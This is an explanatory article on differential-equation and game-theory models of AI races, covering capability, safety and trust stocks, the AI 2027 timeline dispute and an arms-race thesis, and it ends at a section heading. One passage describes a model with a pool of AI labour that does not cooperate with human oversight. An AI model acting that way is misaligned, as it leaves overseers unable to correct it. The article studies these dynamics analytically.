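# Differential-equation models of AI races: capability, safety and trust as linked quantities that change over time

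## What a differential-equation model of an AI race is

A differential-equation model of an AI race is a set of equations that track a few quantities describing competing AI developers, such as how capable their systems are, how well they can keep those systems safe and how much the developers trust one another. Each equation gives how fast one quantity is changing, based on the current values of the quantities that affect it. A modeller picks starting values, and a computer calculates how the quantities change over the following months or years. People build such models to study, for example, whether safety work can improve as fast as capability while two firms compete, and what would happen if both slowed down.

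### The race problem

A developer that gets ahead of its rivals gains customers, investment and influence. But if its systems go badly wrong, the harm may fall on everyone, including rivals who took more care. Each developer therefore bears only part of the harm its haste may cause, and each can reason that slowing down alone would give someone else the lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe this reasoning as one obstacle to slowing AI development. They add that rivals with a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain themselves, so the race is not inevitable.

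Public debate about AI has recently turned to how fast capability and risk prevention grow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capability so that prevention can catch up, partly because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the leading company can pull others towards better practice, but that its lead also accelerates the whole field. Amodei runs one of the competitors, and critics of government intervention have warned that it could protect the firms already in the lead. His claim is that capability is outrunning prevention while rivals react to each other, and differential equations are a natural way to write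 that down.

### Stocks, flows and loops

Suppose an AI company keeps a list of known, unfixed safety problems. The number of problems on the list is a **stock**, a quantity that accumulates or drains over time. The number of problems that testers add each month and the number that engineers fix each month are **flows**, the rates at which the stock rises and falls. A stock at any later date equals its starting value plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*).

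An **ordinary differential equation** (ODE) gives the stock's rate of change at each moment from the current values of the stocks. Say that testers find 20 new problems a month, and that engineers fix problems at a monthly rate equal to half the list. Writing Q for the number of open problems,

dQ/dt = 20 − 0.5Q

The left side is how fast Q is changing, here in problems per month. The right side is the inflow minus the outflow. A reader who understands this equation can follow most others in the field, because the larger models consist of several equations like it, with one stock appearing in another's equation.

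A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flow, directly or through other stocks. A **balancing loop** counteracts a change. For example, a longer list leads to more fixes, which shorten the list. A **reinforcing loop** amplifies a change, as when better AI systems help engineers build still better ones. Reinforcing loops can also amplify a decline. In an example from Martin and colleagues, borrowers who repay earn better credit scores and so get further loans, while a group that starts to default can end up with lower scores and fewer loans. Repayments also take time to affect a score. Such delays matter in AI too, since a safety method that researchers start on today may not be ready for years.

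Capability tends to grow by percentages, so modellers often put it on a **logarithmic scale**. A stock that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which rise by about 0.69 each year and form a straight line on a graph. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 50 to 100.

### Three steps by hand

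A simulation of the problem list starts with an empty list, calculates the flows, applies them for a month, and repeats with the new total.

| Month | Open at start | Found | Fixed | Open at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

A computer running a model of an AI race does much the same calculation, with more stocks and much shorter steps. Short steps matter because the table holds each month's flows constant, whereas engineers would start fixing problems in the first week. The exact answer after three months is about 31 open problems. Half-month steps give about 33, and shorter steps reduce the error roughly in proportion to their length. Martin and colleagues note that people can keep track of the consequences in their heads only for the simplest systems, which is why modellers use simulation.

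The list grows more slowly each month because it is approaching 40 problems, the length at which engineers fix 20 a month and testers find 20. That is an **equilibrium**, a state in which the quantities stop changing. It is **stable** because the list returns to it after a small disturbance. If a bad week raises the list to 48, engineers fix 24 a month while testers still find 20, so the list shrinks back toward 40.

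Changing one rule can make the list grow forever. Suppose engineers still fix half the list each month while it holds 60 problems or fewer, but a longer list overwhelms them and they fix only 15. A list of 59 still shrinks towards 40, but a list of 61 grows by 5 a month without end. Sixty is now a **tipping point**, a value beyond which the system keeps moving away from its old equilibrium or settles at a different one.

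The two versions would produce identical records as long as the list stayed below 60, so a company that had known only quiet years could not tell from its own data which version described it. Yet one ends in a manageable backlog and the other can end in collapse. Choosing between them is a **structural assumption**, a choice about which stocks exist, what affects what, and the shape of the curve for each effect, rather than about the numbers put in. For any model of an AI race, it is worth asking how much of the conclusion comes from evidence and how much from structural assumptions.

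### The one-shot alternative

The best-known formal model of an AI race does not include time. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

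A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a slight cut in precautions can outweigh most differences in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. (It shares a word with the equilibrium of a stock, but it is a condition on choices and involves no motion.) The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level and one of them trims its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth e times the safety level. Against that, the team would have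 won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. With e and μ both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

So more teams and more enmity mean more danger. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two-thirds if every team knows everyone's. That finding has not held up as a general rule. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a related model in which rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover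 they are far apart, or harder if they are close. The result changed because the set-up of the game changed, not because anyone had observed a new race. A plain-language companion piece, *Information in risky technology races*, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities appears beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, but cautions against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

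Researchers still use one-shot models, which are better for some questions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses one to study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states do best to pause.

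### What a single choice leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually reducing their precautions as each sees the others do the same. But their formulas give only the end point of this process, and a footnote mentions a dynamic process as one possible refinement. Nothing in the game accumulates. A team's capability is set in a single draw, and a team that has neglected safety for five years is in the same position as one that has just started neglecting it. The game also has no delays, so a safety programme takes full effect as soon as a team chooses it.

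In this game, the gap between teams never changes, so no team can catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to complete safety, so a narrow lead makes the leader less safe. Enmity is fixed too. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing it by building trust and merging projects, but their game has no equation for how fast trust grows or whether it recovers after someone breaks an agreement. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model. They call a sequence of moves more realistic, and expect that pausing would then make sense only until the gains from further safety fell below the gains from being first.

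Some experimental evidence suggests that this missing history affects what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step of progress, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

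A later exploratory analysis found that participants were clearly more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had done so. They also tended to play unsafe when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The results are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, because players risked only a setback to themselves rather than a disaster that would affect everyone. Still, they are a reason to want a model in which players can react to the previous round, which a one-shot game doesn't have.

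The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' game reason about one another's incentives, whereas a developer in a plain ODE model follows whatever rule the modeller has written for it, even when that rule no longer makes sense. Fudenberg and Koh, among others, combine strategic reasoning with differential equations by letting firms choose their speed continuously, but this requires harder mathematics.

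### Two traditions

The idea of writing a rivalry as differential equations goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Richardson began trying to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He arrived at a pair of equations in which each country's arms respond to the other's. They received little attention until his book *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960, seven years after his death. The equations leave out deliberate calculation, and Richardson described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Modellers of AI still draw on them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attackers and defenders building up AI capability against each other, and cites the arms-race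 literature that Richardson began as its direct antecedent.

The other tradition is **system dynamics**, which draws a problem as stocks, flows and feedback loops and simulates it. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it. In the 1950s, managers at General Electric could not understand why their household-appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls making columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page, then using the company's hiring rules to work out how many people it would hire the following week. That gave him new figures for the next line, and he repeated the process for each week. Employment could swing even when orders stayed constant, so the cause could lie in the company's own rules rather than the business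 cycle.

Computers soon replaced the notebook. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* dates the first purpose-built programming language to 1958. Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* followed in 1961, and Lane's *Fons et origo* (2022) calls it the founding work of the field. Forrester later modeled cities and concluded that building low-cost housing made poor districts poorer. According to Martin and colleagues, critics replied that the model reflected the assumptions and worldview of Forrester and a circle of collaborators, and neglected those of people who had lived in such places. Later practitioners responded by involving the people concerned in building the models.

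### An invented example

The following sections build one small example with made-up developers, adding one equation at a time. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Published models usually combine data with assumptions, and it can be hard to tell which of them produced a result. This example uses no data, so every result must come from the equations and the chosen numbers, and changing one equation while keeping the rest fixed shows what that equation contributes. Determining whether a real company behaves as the equation assumes requires evidence about real companies.

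## Choosing the actors, stocks and boundaries

Before writing any equations, a modeller decides which actors to include, which quantities accumulate, which are set outside the model and what units to use. These decisions can determine a result before the modeller chooses any parameter values, because a model cannot show an effect that works through something it leaves out.

### Who is in the race

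The racers can be firms or states. A model of firms can represent customers, investors and staff who move to a rival. But it often treats the law as fixed, so it cannot represent a government tightening the rules after an accident. A model of states can include defence budgets and export controls, but if each state has a single AI programme, the model leaves out competition between firms in the same country.

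A model with two developers is easier to study than one with more, but it leaves out some effects. With three or more, a developer that sees signs of racing may not know which rival is responsible, and a third developer can overtake two that hold back. The number of stocks also grows quickly as developers are added. If each developer has its own level of trust in each rival, the model needs two trust stocks for two developers and twenty for five.

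Some models have no racers. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, tracks two pools of AI labour used to build new AI, one that cooperates with human oversight and one that does not. Each pool shapes the next generation of systems. This structure suits the question of whether oversight can keep up, but it cannot represent one firm cutting corners because another did, since the model contains no firms.

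### Stocks, outside forces and units

A stock is a quantity that would still exist if time stopped, such as capability but not monthly spending. If a model treats safety as a stock, a developer may need years to make up for past neglect.

It also matters whether developers share a stock or each have their own. If safety knowledge is a single stock for the whole industry, fed by a single industry-wide research effort, no developer can free-ride on another, because the model doesn't distinguish their efforts. Giving each developer its own sealed-off stock also rules out free-riding, since nobody benefits from anyone else's research. To show free-riding, a modeller has to track each developer's effort separately and let some of the results reach its rivals.

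An **exogenous** quantity affects the model, but nothing in the model affects it. It may stay constant or follow a path that the modeller sets in advance. EleutherAI hold human labour constant and do not try to predict how fast AI labour grows. If misbehaviour surges in their model, developers therefore cannot slow down in response unless the modeller imposes the slowdown.

Quantities that a modeller adds, subtracts or compares need a common unit. EleutherAI measure AI labour relative to the human labour that goes into building AI. If the two are equal, removing the AI would roughly halve progress, and if there is twice as much AI labour as human labour, removing it would cut progress by about two-thirds. This ratio is hard to measure, but its meaning is at least clear.

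The invented example starts with one developer and later gains a rival. The developer's capability stock is measured as a multiple of its starting level. Safety, measured in the same unit, is the highest level of capability that the developer could handle safely. The natural logarithms of capability and safety are **log capability** (c) and **log safety** (z), and the **capability-safety gap** is D = c − z. If a developer's systems are twice as capable as it could handle safely, D is about 0.69, whatever the starting level.

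The example leaves out governments, the public and the supply of chips, so an accident cannot lead to a new law. A single safety stock also hides differences between dangers. A developer that is good at preventing criminals from misusing its systems but bad at controlling the systems themselves gets one number for both.

### A model of pausing AI

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams spend three months on AI safety projects. Its project list for early 2026, *AI Safety Camp 11*, included a plan to model possible routes to an international treaty pausing AI development. The plan promised strategic insights for PauseAI, a campaign group, and its allies, though it did not assume that a treaty was the best option. In June 2026, *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, explained how the project team built its model of AI development, public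 harm and regulation in the simulation tool Insight Maker.

The team's purpose largely determined the model's boundary. Their early attempts produced detailed subsystems that were hard to connect, so they began writing plain-English accounts of cause and effect. They then included a quantity only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of those accounts. Each account had to concern limits on AI capability and be supported by research.

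The model has three layers. *Reality* holds the technical and market forces behind AI development. These feed into *perception*, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into *response*, where industry influence, activism and public concern shape national and international regulation. Regulation then restrains development in the reality layer.

Four core loops run through these layers:

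- Capability feeds on itself, because better AI provides better tools for research and attracts investment.
- Better AI also helps safety researchers, who gain better tools and more advanced systems to study. But the systems they need to control become more powerful at the same time.
- Growing capability causes harm and raises future risk. Public grievance builds up and leads to regulation, which limits capability.
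- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while vested interests obstruct it.

None of these loops has a separate capability stock for each firm or country. International rivalry enters mainly as a political argument that can draw governments' attention away from safety when they decide what to regulate. The core loops therefore cannot show one country catching up while another pauses, a common worry about a pause.

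To keep the mathematics simple, WillPetillo and colleagues put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which many of the model's assumptions break down. A scale with an upper limit doesn't suit a stock that grows exponentially, because a capability of 0.4 can double to 0.8, but doubling again gives 1.6, which has no meaning. The modeller has to stop the run or slow the growth near the limit, and slowing it would bend the curve for reasons unrelated to AI. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but it has no built-in point that stands for AGI.

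The team also replaced sudden incidents with a steady incident rate. They acknowledge that this is artificial, because public anger often follows major news events, whose timing is unpredictable. This choice can determine whether regulation happens in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major incident adds 12 points of public grievance and happens once every two years on average. Grievance fades at a yearly rate equal to its current level, and legislators act only when it passes 10. With a steady rate, incidents add 6 points a year, so grievance never rises above 6 if it starts lower, and no law passes. With sudden incidents, the first one raises grievance to at least 12, which is above the threshold for legislators to act.

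WillPetillo and colleagues mainly conclude that the path from an advance in AI to a new regulation has many steps, and that some of the pressure to regulate is lost or delayed at each. If a path had five steps and each passed on 80% of the pressure, only about a third would reach the end. They therefore argue that a modest-looking transparency law could matter a great deal if it helped governments respond sooner to incidents. They also look for steps that could amplify the pressure, as when the public reacts to an incident more strongly than its direct harm warrants.

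These suggestions are reasonable, but they follow largely from drawing the path as a long chain. The team did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the numbers to see which results still hold. They said they lacked the time and suitable tools, and called it the natural next step.

### When a limiter catches up

The same team built a much smaller model in which a limiter tries to restrain a growing capacity. The capacity could be AI capability, for example, and the limiter regulation. They report that the outcome depends on how strongly the gap between the two drives the limiter, compared with how fast capacity accelerates. They give this result in words, and a simple pair of equations reproduces it. With K for capacity and L for the limiter,

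dK/dt = a(K − L)

dL/dt = m(K − L)

Both stocks grow in proportion to the gap between them. The number a sets how fast the gap lets capacity grow, and m sets how fast the gap makes the limiter grow. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate of change of the gap, G = K − L:

dG/dt = (a − m)G

If m is smaller than a, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If m equals a, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If m is larger than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off. In the table, capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at zero, and a is 0.5 per year.

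| Ratio m/a | Capacity after 4 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 13.8 | 296 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

This agrees with WillPetillo and colleagues, who say that other quantities affect only when growth stops and at what level. That level can still be very high. Starting from the same values, capacity levels off at 1 + 1/(m/a − 1), which is 2 when m/a is 2 but 11 when m/a is 1.1. If a capacity of 5 were already dangerous, a limiter that eventually stopped growth could still do so too late.

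The results depend heavily on the assumption that capacity stops growing as soon as the limiter catches up with it. If capacity instead grew in proportion to its own size, regardless of the limiter, no value of m would stop it.

The other is that the limiter responds to the gap at once. Suppose that it responds to a perceived gap P, which starts at zero and follows the true gap with an average lag of τ years:

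dP/dt = (G − P)/τ

dL/dt = mP

A ratio above 1 is then no longer enough, because the lag must also be shorter than 1/a, which is two years in this example. With a ratio of 2 and a lag of one year, capacity climbs to about 2.4 before settling back to 2. With a lag of three years, it swings up and down by growing amounts. These equations also make capacity shrink whenever the limiter is ahead, which in practice might mean withdrawing systems already in use. Delay plays a large part in the larger model, so it would be unwise to apply the two-stock result to it without checking.

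### Two nations and their autonomous weapons

In an earlier model, the two rivals are countries and the AI is in their weapons. Wilmes (2023) studied when competition over systems such as military drones turns into an arms race in *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology carried out at the Dutch research institute TNO.

Both nations are fictitious. Nation A is richer and starts with a technological lead, but it requires more human control, so it needs more people to operate each system. Nation B is weaker, but its economy is growing faster. Each nation has a stock of autonomous systems under development and a stock of systems in service, which old systems leave when they are retired. The model also tracks the quality of these systems, the personnel who run them and the money available.

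Each nation estimates how many systems its rival has, adds the margin of superiority it wants and orders more if it has fewer than that total. On its own, this is a balancing loop that closes the gap between what the nation has and what it wants. But each nation's new systems raise the number its rival wants, so the two balancing loops together form a reinforcing one. This part of the model builds on a 1985 system-dynamics version of Richardson's arms-race equations.

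The model treats economic growth and scientific progress as exogenous. Wilmes argues that civilian demand also drives AI research, so an arms race need not determine its pace. The model also excludes war, diplomacy, trade and third countries. Distrust appears only as a fixed bias that makes a nation over- or underestimate its rival by up to 25%, so neither agreements nor betrayals can change how much nations trust each other. Wilmes acknowledges that such biases change in reality, citing American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

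Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times. Each run simulated 30 years and used different values from ranges based on published data, calculations and estimates. Some ranges were extremely wide. For example, the share of the military budget spent on autonomous systems could start anywhere from 0.1% to 90%. A run counted as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than 50% in five years.

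About 40% of the runs met that definition. Wilmes gave every value in a range equal weight, whether it was likely or not, so this figure is not the probability of an arms race in the real world. In about two-thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its economic output on defence, a level Wilmes used to mark extreme cases. Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other, and when B started weak but its AI improved fast.

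Wilmes then tested several policies, with 1,000 runs for each. Some capped the autonomy of either nation's weapons at a level where a system can suggest an action but needs human approval to carry it out. In others, nation A interfered with B's programme. The winner was the nation with the larger stock of autonomous systems at the end, after adjusting for their effectiveness.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races that A won |
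|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% |
| Cap once either nation reaches it | 32% | 10% |
| A restricts B's technology and skilled staff | 35% | 18% |
| A restricts B's funding | 14% | 54% |
| A restricts all of these | 10% | 87% |

Wilmes concludes that caps on autonomy are undesirable for A, because they leave the nations to compete on numbers alone. The thesis is inconsistent about whether caps prevent races. The results show clearly fewer races with a cap from the start, but one passage tries to explain why there are slightly more.

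In Wilmes's model, arms races disappeared when both nations interfered with each other's funding, technology and staff. Wilmes therefore suggests that mutual sabotage is the best option for reducing the number of races, assuming it works. The model defines an arms race as a rise in defence spending, and sabotage blocks funding. Wilmes notes that the result was to be expected. Sabotage in the model also costs nothing, never fails and cannot start a war, because war is outside the model's boundary. The finding follows from these modelling choices and gives no reason to think that real countries would be safer if they sabotaged each other.

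### Putting numbers on vague concepts

The thesis measures autonomy on a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human completely. The levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Yet in the equations, a step from level 1 to 2 adds as much effectiveness as a step from 9 to 10, which Wilmes doubts is realistic.

Critics of system dynamics argue more generally that precise numbers make poorly understood concepts look settled. A graph in which public grievance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 looks like a measurement, even if nobody has worked out how to measure grievance.

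WillPetillo and colleagues reply that they experienced the opposite. When they had to make their assumptions precise enough to calculate with, they noticed uncomfortable ones they had never examined. For example, anyone who writes an equation for how grievance leads to regulation has to decide whether doubling grievance doubles regulation, a question that a writer can leave open in prose without anyone noticing. The team found that their list of unknowns grew as they developed the model.

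This is a good argument for building a model, but it applies less to people who use a model someone else built. The team designed the model's adjustable settings mainly for activists and policymakers. To keep the display readable, they put some of the logic in hidden code and grouped parts of the model into collapsible folders. Someone who moves a slider and watches a line change has not done the work that made the builders less certain. The team warns that the results depend entirely on the assumptions and are somewhat arbitrary, but people can easily share a graph without the warning.

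Making an assumption visible also does not show whether it is true. WillPetillo and colleagues reconsidered their model's logic when it produced results they found implausible. This can catch mistakes, but if a team keeps revising a model until its results look right, the results are no longer independent evidence for what the team already believed. Another team with different expectations could follow the same procedure and arrive at a different model.

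Using ranges, as Wilmes did, avoids claiming to know a single correct value, but Wilmes warns that it can also tempt researchers to give up too early on finding better numbers. Ranges also don't cover uncertainty about the equations themselves. In every run with mutual sabotage, the sabotage succeeded and the victim had no way to respond with force, because the equations were written that way.

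## Writing the capability equation

Better AI systems can help people build the next ones. Anyone who writes an equation for capability has to decide how strong that help is, and in the long run few other choices affect the results as much. A simple way to write it is

dC/dt = C^φ

where C is capability, time runs in years, and the **growth exponent** φ (phi) sets how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. At φ = 0 it has no effect, and C rises by the same amount every year. At φ = 1, C grows by a steady percentage.

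### What the exponent does

Suppose C starts at 1. Dividing both sides by C^φ and integrating gives, for any φ other than 1,

C^(1−φ) = 1 + (1 − φ)t

With φ = 0.8, the right side after five years is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, so C^0.2 = 2 and C = 2^5 = 32. With φ = 1, the solution is e^t, and e^5 is about 148. With φ = 1.2, the right side is 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. The left side is now 1/C^0.2, so C grows without limit as t approaches five years.

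| Years | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. If capability starts at 1, blow-up happens after 1/(φ − 1) years, which is ten years for φ = 1.1 and two for φ = 1.5. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. At φ = 1.2 that is 13% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. At φ = 0.8 each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

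No real quantity becomes infinite, so a blow-up means the equation has stopped describing the world. Something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes, must slow growth before that date. The equation doesn't show where growth would then level off.

After one year, the highest figure in the table is only about 23% above the lowest, so with noisy measurements a modeller could easily fit all three curves to the same early data.

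### Returns to research

In a **software intelligence explosion**, AI systems doing AI research would accelerate AI progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this is plausible. Their argument centres on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

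Suppose AI does all the research, and software twice as good does twice as much research a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software needs about 1.78 times as much research as the previous one, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the notation above, φ = 2 − 1/r if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

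Davidson and Houlden built a simulation on this idea in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They hold computing power constant, make research labour proportional to the level of software, and set a limit on how good software can get. Their values for r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling of the software level takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 0.6 times as long, so progress can either slow down or accelerate within this range. They also assume that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, when AI first takes over the research.

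The evidence for r comes largely from estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) of how fast software has improved as research effort grew. Davidson and Houlden raise these figures because better software can do new things as well as do old things more efficiently. They set both the size of that adjustment and the initial speed-up by judgement, and they acknowledge the guesswork. The historical data also come from years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments, so they cannot directly show what happens when research labour grows but the number of chips does not.

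### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known dispute about the shape of a capability curve concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group also released a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler version of the model extended a trend in **time horizons**, measured by the research organisation METR. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people an hour. The group started from a horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which is the equation above with φ at about 1.15.

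In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal adds up the doubling times on that curve (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) and gets 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. When one reader ran the group's simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

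The curve also makes the target matter less. The model's two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed widely about what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 10% curve reaches Jurkovic's target after about 29 months and Lifland's after about 37. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same targets are more than two years apart. (These figures leave out the model's other adjustments.)

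titotal objected to the alternative curve too. The group called it exponential, but a separate part of the model assumed that AI would speed up research, and this bent the "exponential" curve upwards as well. Run backwards, that part also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic had estimated.

METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Across six curves that could arguably fit the data, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

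### The reply

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agrees that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and how fast doublings shorten. But the nanosecond test lowers the starting horizon while keeping the first doubling time fixed. The response argues that the first doubling time should be lengthened too, because how hard the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is.

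Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Applying the 10% rule backwards over those doublings gives a first doubling time of about 16 years, and the curve reaches infinity about 160 years later than before. This answers the nanosecond test well, but it does not help with the real starting point of 15 minutes, from which the curve still reaches infinity in 45 months.

The modellers also found that the backward run had exposed a bug in how they calculated AI's effect on research speed. Fixing it delayed the median date by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller ones the modellers found themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The modellers paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

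They kept the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more than 45% weight. METR defines a horizon by how long tasks take people, so an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever reaches that level, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. They add that long projects draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one year to two may be easier than going from one minute to two.

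The modellers had doubted the first argument in their original write-up, because METR scores AI on its absolute success rate. If that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for a system better than any person. titotal pointed out that the modellers had not endorsed the argument, and objected that a literally infinite horizon implies a task that would take a person infinite time. The modellers now consider a finite horizon possible but less likely. Even if they are right, an infinite horizon at some future level of capability would not establish when the curve starts to bend, or whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last or 2%. Lifland estimated the difficulty of doublings at different lengths without looking at what the estimates implied, and the results suggested that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones.

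### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced the old model in December 2025. Its successor measures capability by effective compute, which is the amount of computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally good system. Its main equations, simplified, are

effective compute = training compute × A

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the computing power available for experiments.

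The last two terms both create feedback. As effective compute grows, the share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, which increases throughput. AI's taste in choosing experiments also improves, and it replaces the researchers it surpasses. If taste grows as A^m while coding and computing power stay fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β+m). So φ is 1 − β + m, and growth accelerates if m is greater than β. In this form, growth may or may not accelerate after people stop contributing, whereas the *AI 2027* curve fixes the outcome in advance.

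*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters accelerated through research taste alone. In the median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last.

With median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Kokotajlo and colleagues break down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

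| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it reaches superhuman coding | 2 |
| Including computing power for experiments | 1 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| New estimates for other parameters | 1 |

Part of the first item came from the group's unnoticed assumption that software improvements do not get harder to find over time. Under that assumption, doubling the speed of research would double the growth rate of software forever. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that better modelling changed their forecasts more than new evidence did. Competent forecasters had published a result that could shift by years depending on the form of their equations, and they found this out only when they rebuilt the model.

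The new model was still sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Changing the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the model's predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

### What the current version measures and guesses

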